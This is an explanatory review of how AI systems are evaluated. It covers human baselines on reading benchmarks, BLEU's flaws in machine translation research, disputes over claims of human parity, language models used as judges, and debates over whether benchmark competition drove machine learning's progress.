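| MultiRC (reading several sentences) | all 166 | majority of four | 81.8 | 89.6 |
| WiC (word meanings) | 300 of 1,400 | average of individuals | 80.0 | 77.7 |

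People and systems thus mostly took different tests. A small random sample makes the human score imprecise, though it doesn't bias it against people. With 100 items, the standard error of the human score on BoolQ is about three points, so the system's lead of 3.4 points could easily be chance.

Other differences did favour the systems. They had trained on the dataset, often on thousands of examples, and could pick up its artifacts and its annotators' habits. The people who did most of the SuperGLUE tasks had practised on 30. Pay ranged from $3.60 an hour on one task to $23.75 on others, and for MultiRC nobody reported it. On the original SQuAD, the human score came from comparing one worker's answer with those of others, so someone who highlighted a slightly longer phrase lost points. (Taking a majority vote, on the other hand, flatters people, because a group makes fewer slips than one person.)

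The official answers were sometimes wrong too. One BoolQ question asks whether it is bad to wash your hair with shower gel. The official answer is yes, even though the passage says shower gel is a perfectly acceptable substitute for shampoo. A MultiRC question accepts "mass of the object" as a correct answer but rejects "the object's mass". Careful readers lose points on items like these, while a system may have learned which answer annotators tend to give. Bowman and Dahl make a similar point about ambiguous items, where people report their own judgment and a system predicts the most popular one.

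Declerck and colleagues conclude that there was no real evidence for or against superhuman understanding. They want test makers to train and pay human participants properly, describe them, and publish each person's answers. Their figures for ChatGPT are another reason for caution about these scores. Without training on the tasks, ChatGPT got 58.0 on COPA, a test of cause and effect, where the leading specialised system got 99.4. Yet ChatGPT was the system that millions of people found useful, while the specialised systems could do little besides such tasks.

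### A review of 445 benchmarks

The review by Bean and colleagues found problems related to those criticized in GLUE and SQuAD in language model benchmarks in general, including later ones. They started with 46,114 papers from six conferences, going back to 2018, and used keywords and a language model to narrow them down to 522. Twenty-nine experts in NLP and machine learning then selected 445 of these and answered a fixed list of questions about each.

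Of the 445 benchmarks, 78.2 percent defined what they were measuring. Nearly half of those definitions were of things people disagree about, such as "harmlessness", so only about two benchmarks in five had a widely accepted definition. Just over half (53.4 percent) offered any evidence that the test measured what it was supposed to. Fewer than one in ten used complete real-world tasks. About 12 percent took all their items from whatever data was easily available, and another 27 percent took some.

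The review records whether researchers defended their test's validity, which is easier to establish than whether the test is valid. Researchers may have written a persuasive defense of a test with poor items, or no defense of a test with excellent validity. The review also leaves out tests that companies released without publishing at a conference, including some that appear in product launches.

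Bean and colleagues make eight recommendations. Researchers should define the ability they want to test, keep other skills from affecting the score, choose representative items, and explain the limits of any data they reuse. They should also prepare for contamination, use statistics to compare models, analyse the errors, and argue explicitly that the test is valid. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, an American mathematics exam that students take without calculators. Its questions use numbers that are easy to work with, so a high score doesn't show that a model can handle awkward ones.

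Bean and colleagues also apply the recommendations to GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Its makers wrote new problems, compared models over several runs, and noted that arithmetic slips could hide good reasoning. But they didn't analyse the errors or hold back a private set of problems, and models later did noticeably worse on new problems of the same kind. Bean and colleagues judge GSM8K a generally valid test of school mathematics. They are less sure about using it as evidence of logical reasoning, which its makers also mention, because a model can fail a problem by misreading it, and nobody has separated reading from reasoning.

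## What did reliance on one metric do to machine translation research?

A sentence can have dozens of good translations, and an automatic metric has to give credit to all of them, including ones that nobody thought of when preparing the test. For about twenty years, most machine translation researchers relied on a metric called BLEU, which does this badly.

WMT, the main series of translation contests, has run every year since 2006. That year, 14 teams translated between English and French, German or Spanish. Koehn and Monz (2006), in *Manual and Automatic Evaluation of Machine Translation between European Languages*, scored the entries with BLEU and also had people rate them for fluency (how well the text reads) and adequacy (how much of the meaning it keeps). Because WMT kept collecting human judgments, researchers can see where BLEU went wrong.

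### How BLEU works

Human evaluation could take months, but developers wanted to know every day whether a change had helped. In 2002, Papineni, Roukos and colleagues at IBM proposed an automatic substitute in their paper *BLEU*. Their method counted the words and phrases that a system's output shared with one or more *reference translations* by people.

An *n-gram* is a run of $n$ words. For each length from one to four, BLEU computes the precision $p_n$, the share of the output's n-grams that also occur in a reference. Plain precision would be easy to exploit, because if the reference is "The cat is on the mat", the output "the the the the the the the" gets a perfect score for single words. BLEU therefore *clips* the counts, which means it counts each word at most as many times as it occurs in a reference. "The" occurs twice in this reference, so the precision falls to 2/7.

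A very short output such as "of the" could still have perfect precision, so BLEU also has a *brevity penalty*, $BP$. If $c$ is the length of the output and $r$ the length of the reference, then

$$\text{BLEU} = BP \cdot (p_1\,p_2\,p_3\,p_4)^{1/4}, \qquad BP = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } c > r \\ e^{1-r/c} & \text{if } c \le r \end{cases}$$

In an invented example, the reference translation is "The minister said on Monday that the talks had failed." One system outputs "The minister said on Monday the negotiations had collapsed", which is a good translation. Another outputs "The minister said on Monday that the talks had succeeded", which reverses the meaning.

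| | "…the negotiations had collapsed" | "…that the talks had succeeded" |
|---|---|---|
| Single words | 7/9 | 9/10 |
| Two-word phrases | 4/8 | 8/9 |
| Three-word phrases | 3/7 | 7/8 |
| Four-word phrases | 2/6 | 6/7 |
| Brevity penalty | 0.89 | 1 |
| BLEU | 0.43 | 0.88 |

The mistranslation scores twice as high. (Researchers usually multiply BLEU by 100, so they would call this a lead of 45 points.)

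Papineni and colleagues knew about the problem. They noted that "East Asian economy" is penalized heavily if every reference has "economy of East Asia". But they calculated BLEU over a whole test set, not sentence by sentence, and expected such differences in wording to cancel out when comparing systems. To check, they had 20 people rate translations from Chinese by three commercial systems and two human translators. BLEU's correlation with the ratings was 0.99 for judges who read only the English and 0.96 for judges who also knew Chinese.

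Those correlations are less impressive than they look. They rest on five points, and the two human translators had BLEU scores of 0.19 and 0.26, far above the best system's 0.09. Any metric that captured this gap would have produced high correlations. BLEU also ranked the two closest systems correctly, which was a harder test.

### Where BLEU and human judges disagreed

By 2006, developers were automatically tuning their systems to raise BLEU, and papers routinely presented a higher score as better translation. That year, Callison-Burch, Osborne and Koehn argued in *Re-evaluating the Role of BLEU in Machine Translation Research* that a higher BLEU score was neither necessary nor sufficient for better translation.

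BLEU doesn't check where in a sentence the matching phrases occur. Callison-Burch and colleagues took one system's sentence about a prisoner boarding a plane to Miami and cut it into eight pieces, wherever two neighbouring words didn't appear together in any reference translation. The pieces can be arranged in 8! = 40,320 orders without lowering the score, including one that begins "which will he was, when taken". No real system would write this, so the example mainly shows how crude the formula is.

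Their evidence from real systems is more worrying. In NIST's 2005 evaluation of Arabic translation, the entry that human judges ranked first came sixth out of seven on BLEU. In one reference translation, Iran's foreign minister "would boycott" a conference after the king of Jordan accused Iran of "meddling" in Iraq. The top-ranked entry used "will not attend" and "interfering" instead, and the judges gave it 5 and 4 out of 5 for adequacy. A rival entry matched about as many phrases in the reference but left out that the minister was staying away, and it got 3 and 2.

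The entry was unusual because English speakers had chosen among the machine's suggestions and edited the result. Callison-Burch had written its system description. The other six entries were all statistical systems of the same type, trained on the same data. BLEU explained only 14 percent of the variation in adequacy across all seven entries, but 87 percent when the edited entry was excluded. It was a good guide to adequacy only when the systems being compared were similar.

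A second experiment involved no human help. Callison-Burch and colleagues trained a statistical system on so little data that its BLEU score was only just above that of Systran, a commercial system based on hand-written rules. Three judges rated 300 sentences from each system, and they rated Systran much higher than its BLEU score suggested.

Reliance on BLEU could affect what researchers chose to work on. Some had added grammar or word sense disambiguation to their translation systems and reported no gain in BLEU. Callison-Burch and colleagues thought such work might be worth re-evaluating with human judges. Nobody knows how many good ideas researchers abandoned this way. Some of the methods may not have helped, but a researcher who trusted BLEU could not distinguish those from methods whose benefits it missed. Callison-Burch and colleagues still recommended BLEU for tracking changes to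 a single system and for comparing systems of the same kind.

### An audit of 769 papers

Most researchers went on relying on BLEU alone. For *Scientific Credibility of Machine Translation Research* (2021), Marie, Fujita and Rubino read 769 papers that compared translation systems, published at ACL's conferences from 2010 to 2020. Of these, 98.8 percent used BLEU, and 74.3 percent used it with no other metric and no human evaluation. That share rose to 82.1 percent in the last two years of the period.

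Marie and colleagues counted 108 alternative metrics from the same decade that their creators had shown to agree better with human judgments. Outside the papers that introduced them, 89 percent of these metrics never appeared in an ACL paper on translation.

Researchers also became less careful about how they used BLEU. In 2011, 65 percent of papers tested whether the difference between two scores was statistically significant. No later year matched that, and the share fell sharply after 2016. More researchers also copied scores for competing systems from earlier papers instead of running those systems. This was rare before 2015, but nearly 40 percent of papers did it in 2019 and 2020. The two trends are connected, because a significance test needs the systems' translations, and a copied score comes without them.

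Scores copied from earlier papers often aren't comparable. BLEU depends on how a program splits text into words and whether it ignores capital letters. Marie and colleagues scored one system's translations from Chinese in several common ways, processing the reference to match each time, and got results from 36.6 to 39.5. A free tool called SacreBLEU has standardised the calculation since 2018, but many authors didn't use it.

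In 2019 and 2020, 38.5 percent of papers also said one method was better than another although the systems had learned from different data, or from data prepared differently. Small differences in preparation can change scores a great deal. When Marie and colleagues lowered the maximum length of training sentences from 120 units to 60, their English–German system lost 4.3 points. Authors rarely mention this step.

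In those two years, 38 papers, or 17.4 percent, relied only on BLEU, copied scores, used neither SacreBLEU nor a significance test, and compared systems trained on different data. The audit covers how papers evaluated their methods, not whether their conclusions were wrong. Many of the new methods may have been better, but the papers don't provide good evidence of it.

Habit and convenience probably explain much of this. A researcher who wants to compare a system with ten years of earlier work needs the metric used in that work. Reviewers could also insist on it. Marie and colleagues quote a reviewer for ACL's 2017 conference who was "rather suspicious" of a paper with "only METEOR results and no BLEU". (METEOR is a later metric that gives credit for synonyms.) Researchers kept relying on BLEU despite warnings about metrics. Of the 192 ACL papers on problems of evaluation that Dhar and colleagues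 reviewed, 90 were about metrics, a much higher share than in the rest of machine learning.

### Human judges and a contest for metrics

WMT based its official results on human judgements rather than BLEU, and its organisers changed the judging method several times. Judges first rated fluency and adequacy separately, then compared several translations with one another, and later scored translations on a slider from 0 to 100. More recently, professional translators have marked individual errors.

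Since 2008, WMT has also run a separate contest for metrics, as *Remedy* (2025) describes. Developers use their metrics to score the translations from the main contest, and the organisers calculate how closely each metric agrees with the human judges. This contest produced 79 of the 108 new metrics that Marie and colleagues counted, but for a long time few researchers used these alternatives to BLEU.

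The strongest newer entrants are *learned metrics*, such as COMET, xCOMET and MetricX. These are neural networks trained on earlier human ratings to predict how a judge would rate a translation. They don't need exact matches, so "negotiations" can earn credit where the reference has "talks". The organisers put "Stop Using BLEU" in the title of their 2022 report.

In WMT's 2020 contest, NiuTrans scored 1.1 BLEU points higher than a team from Tohoku University in translation from Japanese, a lead that most papers would have treated as a real improvement. Tohoku scored very slightly higher on chrF, which compares sequences of letters instead of words, but the difference was not significant. The human judges ranked Tohoku first.

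But human judges can also be wrong. WMT often used crowd workers to save money. In *Experts, Errors, and Context* (2021), professional translators marked every error in ten of the best translations from 2020, including some by people. Their rankings differed considerably from those of the crowd workers. Some learned metrics agreed with the professionals better than the crowd workers did, so a metric that disagreed with WMT's official ranking was not necessarily wrong.

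### The claim of human parity

The choice of judges had already caused a public dispute. In March 2018, Microsoft announced that its system translated Chinese news into English as well as professional translators did. In *Achieving Human Parity on Automatic Chinese to English News Translation*, Hassan, Aue and colleagues (2018) defined parity as the absence of a statistically significant difference between human ratings of the machine and professional translations. They didn't rely on BLEU, because they thought comparing translations of such quality with a reference was nearly useless.

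Bilingual crowd workers saw one sentence at a time from WMT's 2017 test and rated how accurately each translation conveyed the original's meaning. Microsoft's best system averaged 69.0 out of 100, and a new set of professional translations averaged 68.5. This evaluation was more careful than most. Hassan and colleagues collected more than 1,800 ratings for each set of translations, repeated the evaluation on other parts of the test, released their data, and warned that the result might not hold for other languages or subjects.

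The definition is weak, however, because it depends on which human translation is used for comparison. WMT's official reference, also by people, averaged only 62.1. Sogou, the winner of the 2017 contest, averaged 62.3, which was not significantly different. By Microsoft's definition, Sogou had therefore already reached parity with the official human translation.

In *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?*, Läubli, Sennrich and Volk (2018) suspected that raters miss many of a machine's mistakes when they judge single sentences. They hired professional translators to choose between Microsoft's output and the professional translations, sometimes for a sentence and sometimes for a whole article. Four of them judged adequacy and another four, who didn't see the Chinese, judged fluency. The table leaves out ties.

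| | Preferred the human translation | Preferred the machine translation |
|---|---|---|
| Adequacy, single sentences | 86 | 103 |
| Adequacy, whole articles | 104 | 74 |
| Fluency, single sentences | 106 | 66 |
| Fluency, whole articles | 99 | 44 |

When the professionals rated the adequacy of single sentences, they had no significant preference between the human and machine translations, like Microsoft's crowd workers, but they preferred the human translation when they rated whole articles. One article was about an app that the human translator always called "WeChat Move the Car". The machine called it "Twitter Move Car", "WeChat mobile" and "WeChat Move" within six sentences. Someone who saw only one of these sentences couldn't have noticed the inconsistency.

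The experiment was small, and the translators often disagreed. It also tested a system that translated each sentence separately, so its results don't show how a system that reads the whole article would do. It is still good evidence against the 2018 claim, especially as the translators preferred the human translation for fluency even when they judged single sentences.

Antonio Toral and colleagues found another problem at about the same time. Some of the "Chinese" articles in WMT's test had been translated from English. Translated text tends to be simpler, and translating it back into English is easier than translating an original. In *Attaining the Unattainable?* (2018), they found that the machine had not reached parity on articles originally written in Chinese.

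Machines soon matched or beat human translators in some of WMT's own results. In 2019, its organisers told readers to treat such a result with "great caution", and noted that machines had not repeated the previous year's parity in the same language pairs. In *Reassessing Claims of Human Parity and Super-Human Performance in Machine Translation* (2020), Toral re-examined the 2019 claims with more context and more proficient judges. Only the claim of parity from English into German held up.

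### Language models as translators and judges

General language models have since overtaken most specialised translation systems. In 2024, human judges placed Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the leading group for nine of WMT's 11 language pairs, although a translation system from the company Unbabel had led the automatic ranking. *Findings of the WMT24 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues, 2024) is subtitled "The LLM Era is Here but MT is Not Solved Yet". *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025), which covers a contest with 30 language pairs, is subtitled "Time to Stop Evaluating on Easy Test Sets".

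General models also scored well in 2026, though the judge was itself a language model. *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (2026) describes this automatic judge, which scored entries in 21 language pairs without references. It consistently ranked GPT 5.5 and other large general models near the top and small open models near the bottom.

The results of WMT's contest for metrics give some support to using language models as judges. The *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (2025) report that large language models were strong at ranking whole systems but did worse on individual passages than baseline metrics that compare a translation with a reference. *North Small Translate*, a 2026 paper from the company Cohere, cites the same findings to argue that xCOMET and MetricX no longer agree well with human judgments. That may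 be true of rankings, but the case for replacing the older metrics is weaker when the goal is to find the bad passages in a document.

The judge can be a small open model rather than a huge commercial one. In *CompactQE*, Guttmann, Fraś and colleagues found that open models with fewer than 30 billion parameters agreed with human rankings of systems more closely than traditional neural metrics did. WMT's organisers apparently reached a similar view in 2026. Their report on that year's metrics contest, cited in *Hy-MT3* (2026), is subtitled "Compact open models are competitive quality evaluators".

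Developers now tune their systems to learned metrics, much as they once did to BLEU. One way is to generate many translations of a sentence and keep the one that a learned metric scores highest. Another, *minimum Bayes risk decoding*, keeps the one that a metric rates as most similar to all the others. In the *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (2025), which used only automatic metrics, the organisers warned that the ranking might favour systems that use these methods. A system will score well on a metric if it has already used that metric, or a similar one, to choose its translations.

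In *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task*, Wu, Troshin and colleagues (2026) had language models compare candidate translations in pairs and vote for the best. Others train systems to produce translations that a learned metric scores highly. Human judges confirmed that one such method, in the *Proceedings of the Tenth Conference on Machine Translation*, produced better translations. Tuning to a good metric can therefore improve translations, but researchers then have to measure the improvement by other means.

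WMT responded by giving human judges a larger role in the evaluation. It had previously used automatic scores to remove weaker entries before human evaluation, which could eliminate a system that people would have liked. Kocmi (2026) promised in *WMT26 General MT shared task* that people would judge every system in 2026. WMT (2026) planned to make this affordable by choosing samples during the evaluation, and reserved the right to exclude obviously bad outliers.

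References have also changed. According to WMT, those for the 2026 metrics contest, where there were any, came from machine translation that people had edited or that had passed an automatic selection and review. A metric that compares entries with such references may favour text that resembles machine output. The FACET judge used no references and still ranked edited machine translations first, with translations that people had written from scratch in the middle. The edited versions may have been more polished. But the judge may also give higher scores to translations that stay close to the original's structure. If so, a system tuned to it would learn to translate too literally.

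## Did competition on shared tests cause the field's progress?

Machine translation improved greatly during the twenty years when most researchers relied on BLEU, so a poor metric evidently doesn't prevent progress. Some defenders of benchmarking go further and think competition on shared tests caused most of machine learning's achievements.

### Donoho's "secret sauce"

David Donoho, a statistician at Stanford, made the strongest version of this claim in 2017. He argued that the "secret sauce" of machine learning was using the common task method and judging systems purely by how well they predict. He observed that the fields where machine learning had succeeded were essentially those that had used the method systematically, such as translation, fingerprint identification and speech recognition.

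That pattern could have another cause. Organisers can only run a contest on a problem with plenty of data and answers that a program can check, and computers learn such problems more easily anyway. Contests on less promising problems are more informative. *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture* (Koch and Peterson, 2024), a sociological history of AI research, mentions a 2017 contest that asked teams to predict how the lives of children and families would turn out. The data was too sparse for the programs of the time, which shows that a contest isn't enough by itself to produce progress.

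Donoho (2023), in *Data Science at the Singularity*, puts more weight on shared code that anyone can rerun exactly. When researchers also have shared data and contests, they can repeat another laboratory's experiment within minutes of hearing about it, and good ideas spread fast. He also thinks that deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers, was not essential. He expects that another method would have improved in much the same way if it had won the 2012 ImageNet contest and attracted the same billions of dollars. He points out that contests had repeatedly brought computers to human-level performance on tasks such as face and fingerprint recognition before deep learning took over.

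This version is more plausible, but it attributes less of the progress to competition. Besides the money, Donoho mentions that the world's computing power has grown perhaps 10,000-fold since smartphones appeared, and that better chips and software have added a further factor of 1,000. Nobody knows what the contests would have achieved without the money and these gains in computing.

### Why rankings can hold when scores don't

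Moritz Hardt, a co-inventor of the Ladder algorithm, offers a more limited defence in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Hardt, 2026). He argues that a benchmark's main scientific product is its ranking of models, not their scores. He gave his reasons in an earlier essay of the same title for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, where he is a director.

Hardt accepts nearly all the criticisms, including that benchmarks narrow research, invite gaming, reproduce social biases, exploit annotators and favour big companies. He also thinks they shouldn't have worked, because researchers put their test sets on the internet when, according to statistical theory, they should have locked them away. He calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning". The introduction to Quanta Magazine's interview with him, *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark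 Art* (2026), says he considers them fundamentally broken but not beyond repair.

He attributes their success to rankings carrying over from one dataset to another even when scores don't. Replications of old tests show this for new data of the same kind. Hardt's more surprising evidence is that popular models rank in much the same order on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pictures in ten categories, as on ImageNet. Researchers also built a dataset called ImageNot from noisy web data, making it as different from ImageNet as they could except in size. When they trained the main ImageNet-era designs on it from scratch, the designs ranked in the same order as on ImageNet.

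Rankings can be reliable even when scores aren't. Suppose a model of quality $q$ scores $f(q)$ on one dataset and $g(q)$ on another. As long as both functions rise with $q$, models rank in the same order on both datasets, even if every score on the second is 12 points lower. Researchers who keep the higher-ranked model will then usually keep real improvements, although they can't tell from its score how well it would do elsewhere.

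However, the ImageNot experiment tested only designs that had succeeded on ImageNet, so it can't show how well other ideas would have done if researchers hadn't dropped them for poor ImageNet scores. It supports the claim that competition led to real improvements, but not that these were the best ones available.

Hardt himself thinks the defence is weaker for language models, because a worse model may rank higher if its training data included more material like the test. His remedy is to train every model on the same practice data before testing it. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt, at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, tried this with 61 models and 24 benchmarks. A model's ranking on one benchmark was a poor guide to its ranking on another before the extra training, but rankings were highly consistent afterward. Testing after extra training measures how good a model can become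 at a task, which matters less to someone who will use the model as it is.

Rankings that combine many tasks are also less stable. Suppose a leaderboard ranks models by their average place on two tests. Model A comes first and B second on one test, and B first and A second on the other, so they tie. Now a weaker model, C, enters. It comes last on the first test but lands between B and A on the second. A's average place drops to 2 while B's stays at 1.5, so B now leads, although neither has changed. (A plain average of scores avoids this, but lets the test with the widest spread of scores count most.)

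The last difficulty is that models are becoming better than the people who grade them. Other models can act as judges, but they favour their own output. Researchers can correct for this bias with some human labels, but if the model being graded is at least as good as the judge, even the best possible correction helps no more than doubling the number of human labels would.

### How contests might have caused progress

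A reliable ranking causes progress only if it changes what researchers do or what somebody pays for. Rankings could have done this in several ways, each of which has a plausible rival explanation.

Shared tests can expose weak ideas. In DARPA's 1987 speech test, a statistical system from BBN narrowly beat a rule-based one from Carnegie Mellon. Five more teams joined the next year, and the statistical approach won decisively. According to John Makhoul, who helped build BBN's system, linguists had dismissed such models as "dumb engineering". Koch and Peterson think the contest settled an argument that years of debate had not. The 1987 round was too loosely controlled to settle much, but the second result is harder to explain away. Still, this type of model dated from the 1960s, and Makhoul says that computers had been too slow, and digital data too scarce, to train it properly. Better hardware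 and more data made the approach practical, and the contest probably helped people recognize this sooner.

Shared tests also make results comparable. Researchers tried out new designs on CIFAR-10, which took little compute, and scaled up the promising ones to ImageNet. More than 15,000 papers reported CIFAR-10 results, and without common data it would have been much harder to tell which designs were worth scaling up. Shared code could also have helped researchers compare results, since anyone who can download a rival's program can test it against their own on any data. But much of that code grew up around ImageNet, as Hardt notes, so it's hard to treat shared data and shared code as separate causes.

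The best argument for competition is that outsiders can win. Neural networks were out of favour in the early 2000s because they were slow and difficult to train. In 2012, AlexNet, a neural network, won the ImageNet contest with an error rate more than ten percentage points below any competitor's. Andrew Gordon Wilson, a machine learning researcher, says in *Perspectives on the State and Future of Deep Learning* (2023) that deep learning carried a stigma and might have taken many more years to be accepted without benchmarks. Church and Liberman report that colleagues held a similar view, saying the field had been slow to appreciate neural networks because it had no way to check whether they were a good idea.

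But AlexNet, from 2012, had nearly the same design as LeNet, a network from 1989. LeNet had three hidden layers and about 10,000 parameters, while AlexNet had eight layers and 60 million. Graphics chips, which didn't come from the contest, made the larger network practical. The contest's organisers provided the training data, over a million labelled pictures from ImageNet, and AlexNet's result convinced people who had ignored neural networks for years. Competition seems to deserve more credit here than in the other cases, mainly for how quickly opinion changed.

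Finally, good scores can persuade funders, and they helped revive DARPA's funding in the 1980s. According to Quanta's introduction, the 1987 test helped bring on an "AI winter", a collapse in funding, but according to Koch and Peterson, the collapse came first and the tests were a response to it. Later investment was much larger. By 2022, the US government was spending over $6 billion a year on AI research, while Google, Microsoft and Meta together spent at least $20 billion. Commercial demand is the obvious rival explanation for this investment. Google and Facebook had huge amounts of data, and their advertising businesses gave them a use for machine learning. Google founded Google Brain in 2011, a year before AlexNet won, and bought DeepMind in 2014. Facebook started its own laboratory in 2013. The contest may therefore have sped up the spending without starting it.

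### Koch and Peterson's history

Koch and Peterson give competition more credit, and more blame, than these cases require. In their account, AI research before the late 1980s was divided into rival schools. Its leaders disagreed about what intelligence was and tested their theories on toy problems, such as stacking virtual blocks. DARPA gave a few of them millions of dollars with hardly any conditions, and its managers often lacked the expertise to judge the results. According to a history that Koch and Peterson quote, the managers judged grantees' presentations by "atmosphere, body language, perspiration, and nervousness."

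Benchmarking replaced earlier standards for judging research with predictive accuracy on tasks that a funder had chosen, so researchers could agree on who had won without agreeing on a theory. Koch and Peterson conclude that the field made its most dramatic progress after researchers gave up control of its agenda, and largely because they did. They consider this a serious challenge to the belief that science needs free exploration to advance.

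Koch and Peterson think the drawback of this competition was an *epistemic monoculture*, their term for a field in which nearly everyone pursues one approach and judges it by one standard. Besides accuracy, researchers in the 1990s and 2000s cared about whether a method was simple, explainable, or able to learn from few examples. Papers often included a *learning curve*, a graph of accuracy against the number of training examples, which favored methods that needed little data. Koch and Peterson say that tables of benchmark scores have largely replaced these graphs, though they don't count how often. Once only accuracy mattered, the safest way to get published was to improve the current best method slightly. After 2012, that meant training a larger neural network on more data, and companies had the largest networks and the most data.

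Koch and Peterson interviewed 45 people, including DARPA managers, the inventors of several methods, and researchers at Google, Microsoft and Apple. They also searched 90,000 papers published at 14 leading conferences between 1993 and 2018 for keywords related to five approaches to machine learning. The number of papers on deep learning rose sharply in 2013, while the numbers for the other approaches stayed roughly level.

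This is good evidence that deep learning accounted for the field's growth, but weaker evidence that it displaced the alternatives. The number of papers about older methods held steady while the field grew, so their share fell, but *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025) repeats the claim that they "rapidly faded away". Authors may also stop mentioning a method in titles and abstracts once it is routine, and Koch and Peterson say that millions of people still use the older methods. The choice of conferences probably didn't exaggerate the shift, because it left out ICLR, founded in 2013, which *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science* (2025) calls the venue closest to deep learning.

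The timing is a bigger problem for the claim that benchmarks caused the monoculture. By Koch and Peterson's own account, several families of methods flourished side by side for about 25 years after DARPA's first speech tests. Benchmarks alone can't have produced a monoculture, and the new factor in 2012 was that one method could exploit far more data and computing power than the rest. Koch and Peterson do say that benchmarks and this new factor worked together. Another possibility is that researchers converged on deep learning because it was better. Yann LeCun, who designed LeNet, made a version of this argument in 2017. He compared preferring methods with a good theory over methods that work to looking for lost keys under a street light.

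Donoho's account of the 2012 contest unexpectedly gives some support to the monoculture argument. He cites later work showing that more explainable designs could have matched AlexNet's result with much less computation. If he is right, the contest may have led the field to settle on one of several good options, largely because of who happened to enter. But that work was done in hindsight, and a method that matched AlexNet in 2012 might not have kept improving for another decade.

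Koch and Peterson also expect the monoculture to spread to other sciences. *From inference to prediction* (2026) reports that since 2015, the number of papers using deep learning has grown faster than total scientific output in all four broad domains of science. The use of linear and logistic regression, which researchers often use to explain rather than just predict, has stagnated or grown more slowly than total output. This shows that deep learning is spreading, but not necessarily the habit of judging research by leaderboards.

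Protein folding is the clearest example of both the success of competition on a shared test and its limits. Biologists had long held a regular contest to predict the shapes of proteins, and DeepMind nearly solved the problem on its second attempt, with AlphaFold. DeepMind was another outsider that succeeded, though a very rich one. Koch and Peterson point out that biologists are no closer to knowing how proteins fold. A field that wants explanations therefore can't assume that better predictions will provide them. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) makes the general point that scientists now use benchmarks to support claims the benchmarks weren't designed to support.

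*Position* (2026) proposes that machine learning researchers should value papers for their ideas, tested with experiments designed for those ideas, rather than for small gains on a leaderboard. This might well produce more interesting papers, but it would also require researchers to agree on which ideas are good, which the rival schools of the 1970s never did.

### Godfrey's gap

Even if competition caused the rise in scores, the systems may not have become more useful to the same extent. Jack Godfrey, who helped create a widely used collection of recorded telephone calls, noticed that systems did much better in academic contests than on the tasks that sponsors in government and industry cared about. Researchers call this difference *Godfrey's gap*.

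One cause is that contests usually draw training and test data from the same source. In practice, developers don't know how people will later use a system, and privacy rules may keep them from seeing the relevant data. Topics and slang also change. The SQuAD replication measured one such gap, between Wikipedia articles and product reviews. Funding agencies have tried to narrow the gap by paying for research on adapting systems to new subjects and on languages with little data, including "surprise" languages.

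Hardt's defence doesn't help much when outsiders have to decide whether to trust a system. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Compass and Certificate* distinguishes relative scores, which give developers a direction, from absolute scores, which outsiders use to make that decision. If rankings are reliable and scores are not, a benchmark can guide developers well but still be poor evidence for a hospital or a ministry. A hospital needs to know how many mistakes a system will make on its own patients' records, which it can't learn from the system's first place on a leaderboard.

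Donoho was more optimistic in 2017. He wrote that a winning program was essentially ready for use because the contest had tested it. In a footnote, he mentioned an exception. Netflix had paid $1 million to the winners of a contest to predict its customers' film choices, but never used the winning program.

Researchers rarely measure what happens once a system is in use. In *NLG Evaluation 2025 vs 2015*, Reiter looks back on ten years of work in his speciality, programs that generate text. He thinks evaluation has improved in some ways. Language models, used carefully as judges, predict usefulness better than BLEU did, and experts now often mark specific errors where crowd workers once gave vague ratings. But in 2025, as in 2015, researchers almost never tested whether a system made any difference in the real world. A senior researcher once agreed with him that the usual metrics didn't mean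 much, but used them anyway because they made it easier to publish and get grants. Reiter also suspects that large AI companies now push for evaluations that make their own products look good.

*Dead Zone of Accountability* (2025) says that even papers in the application tracks of leading conferences, such as EMNLP's industry track, tend to rely entirely on standard datasets. It contrasts these tracks with IAAI, a conference on innovative applications of AI, which asks for measurable benefits.

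Reiter had seen some work on the practical effects of programs that write code, but very little on those that write text. Few studies therefore compare gains on a benchmark with gains in use, and a developer can't tell how much another five points would help users. The popularity of language models is good evidence that they have become much more useful, but people would presumably have wanted better systems even without rankings.
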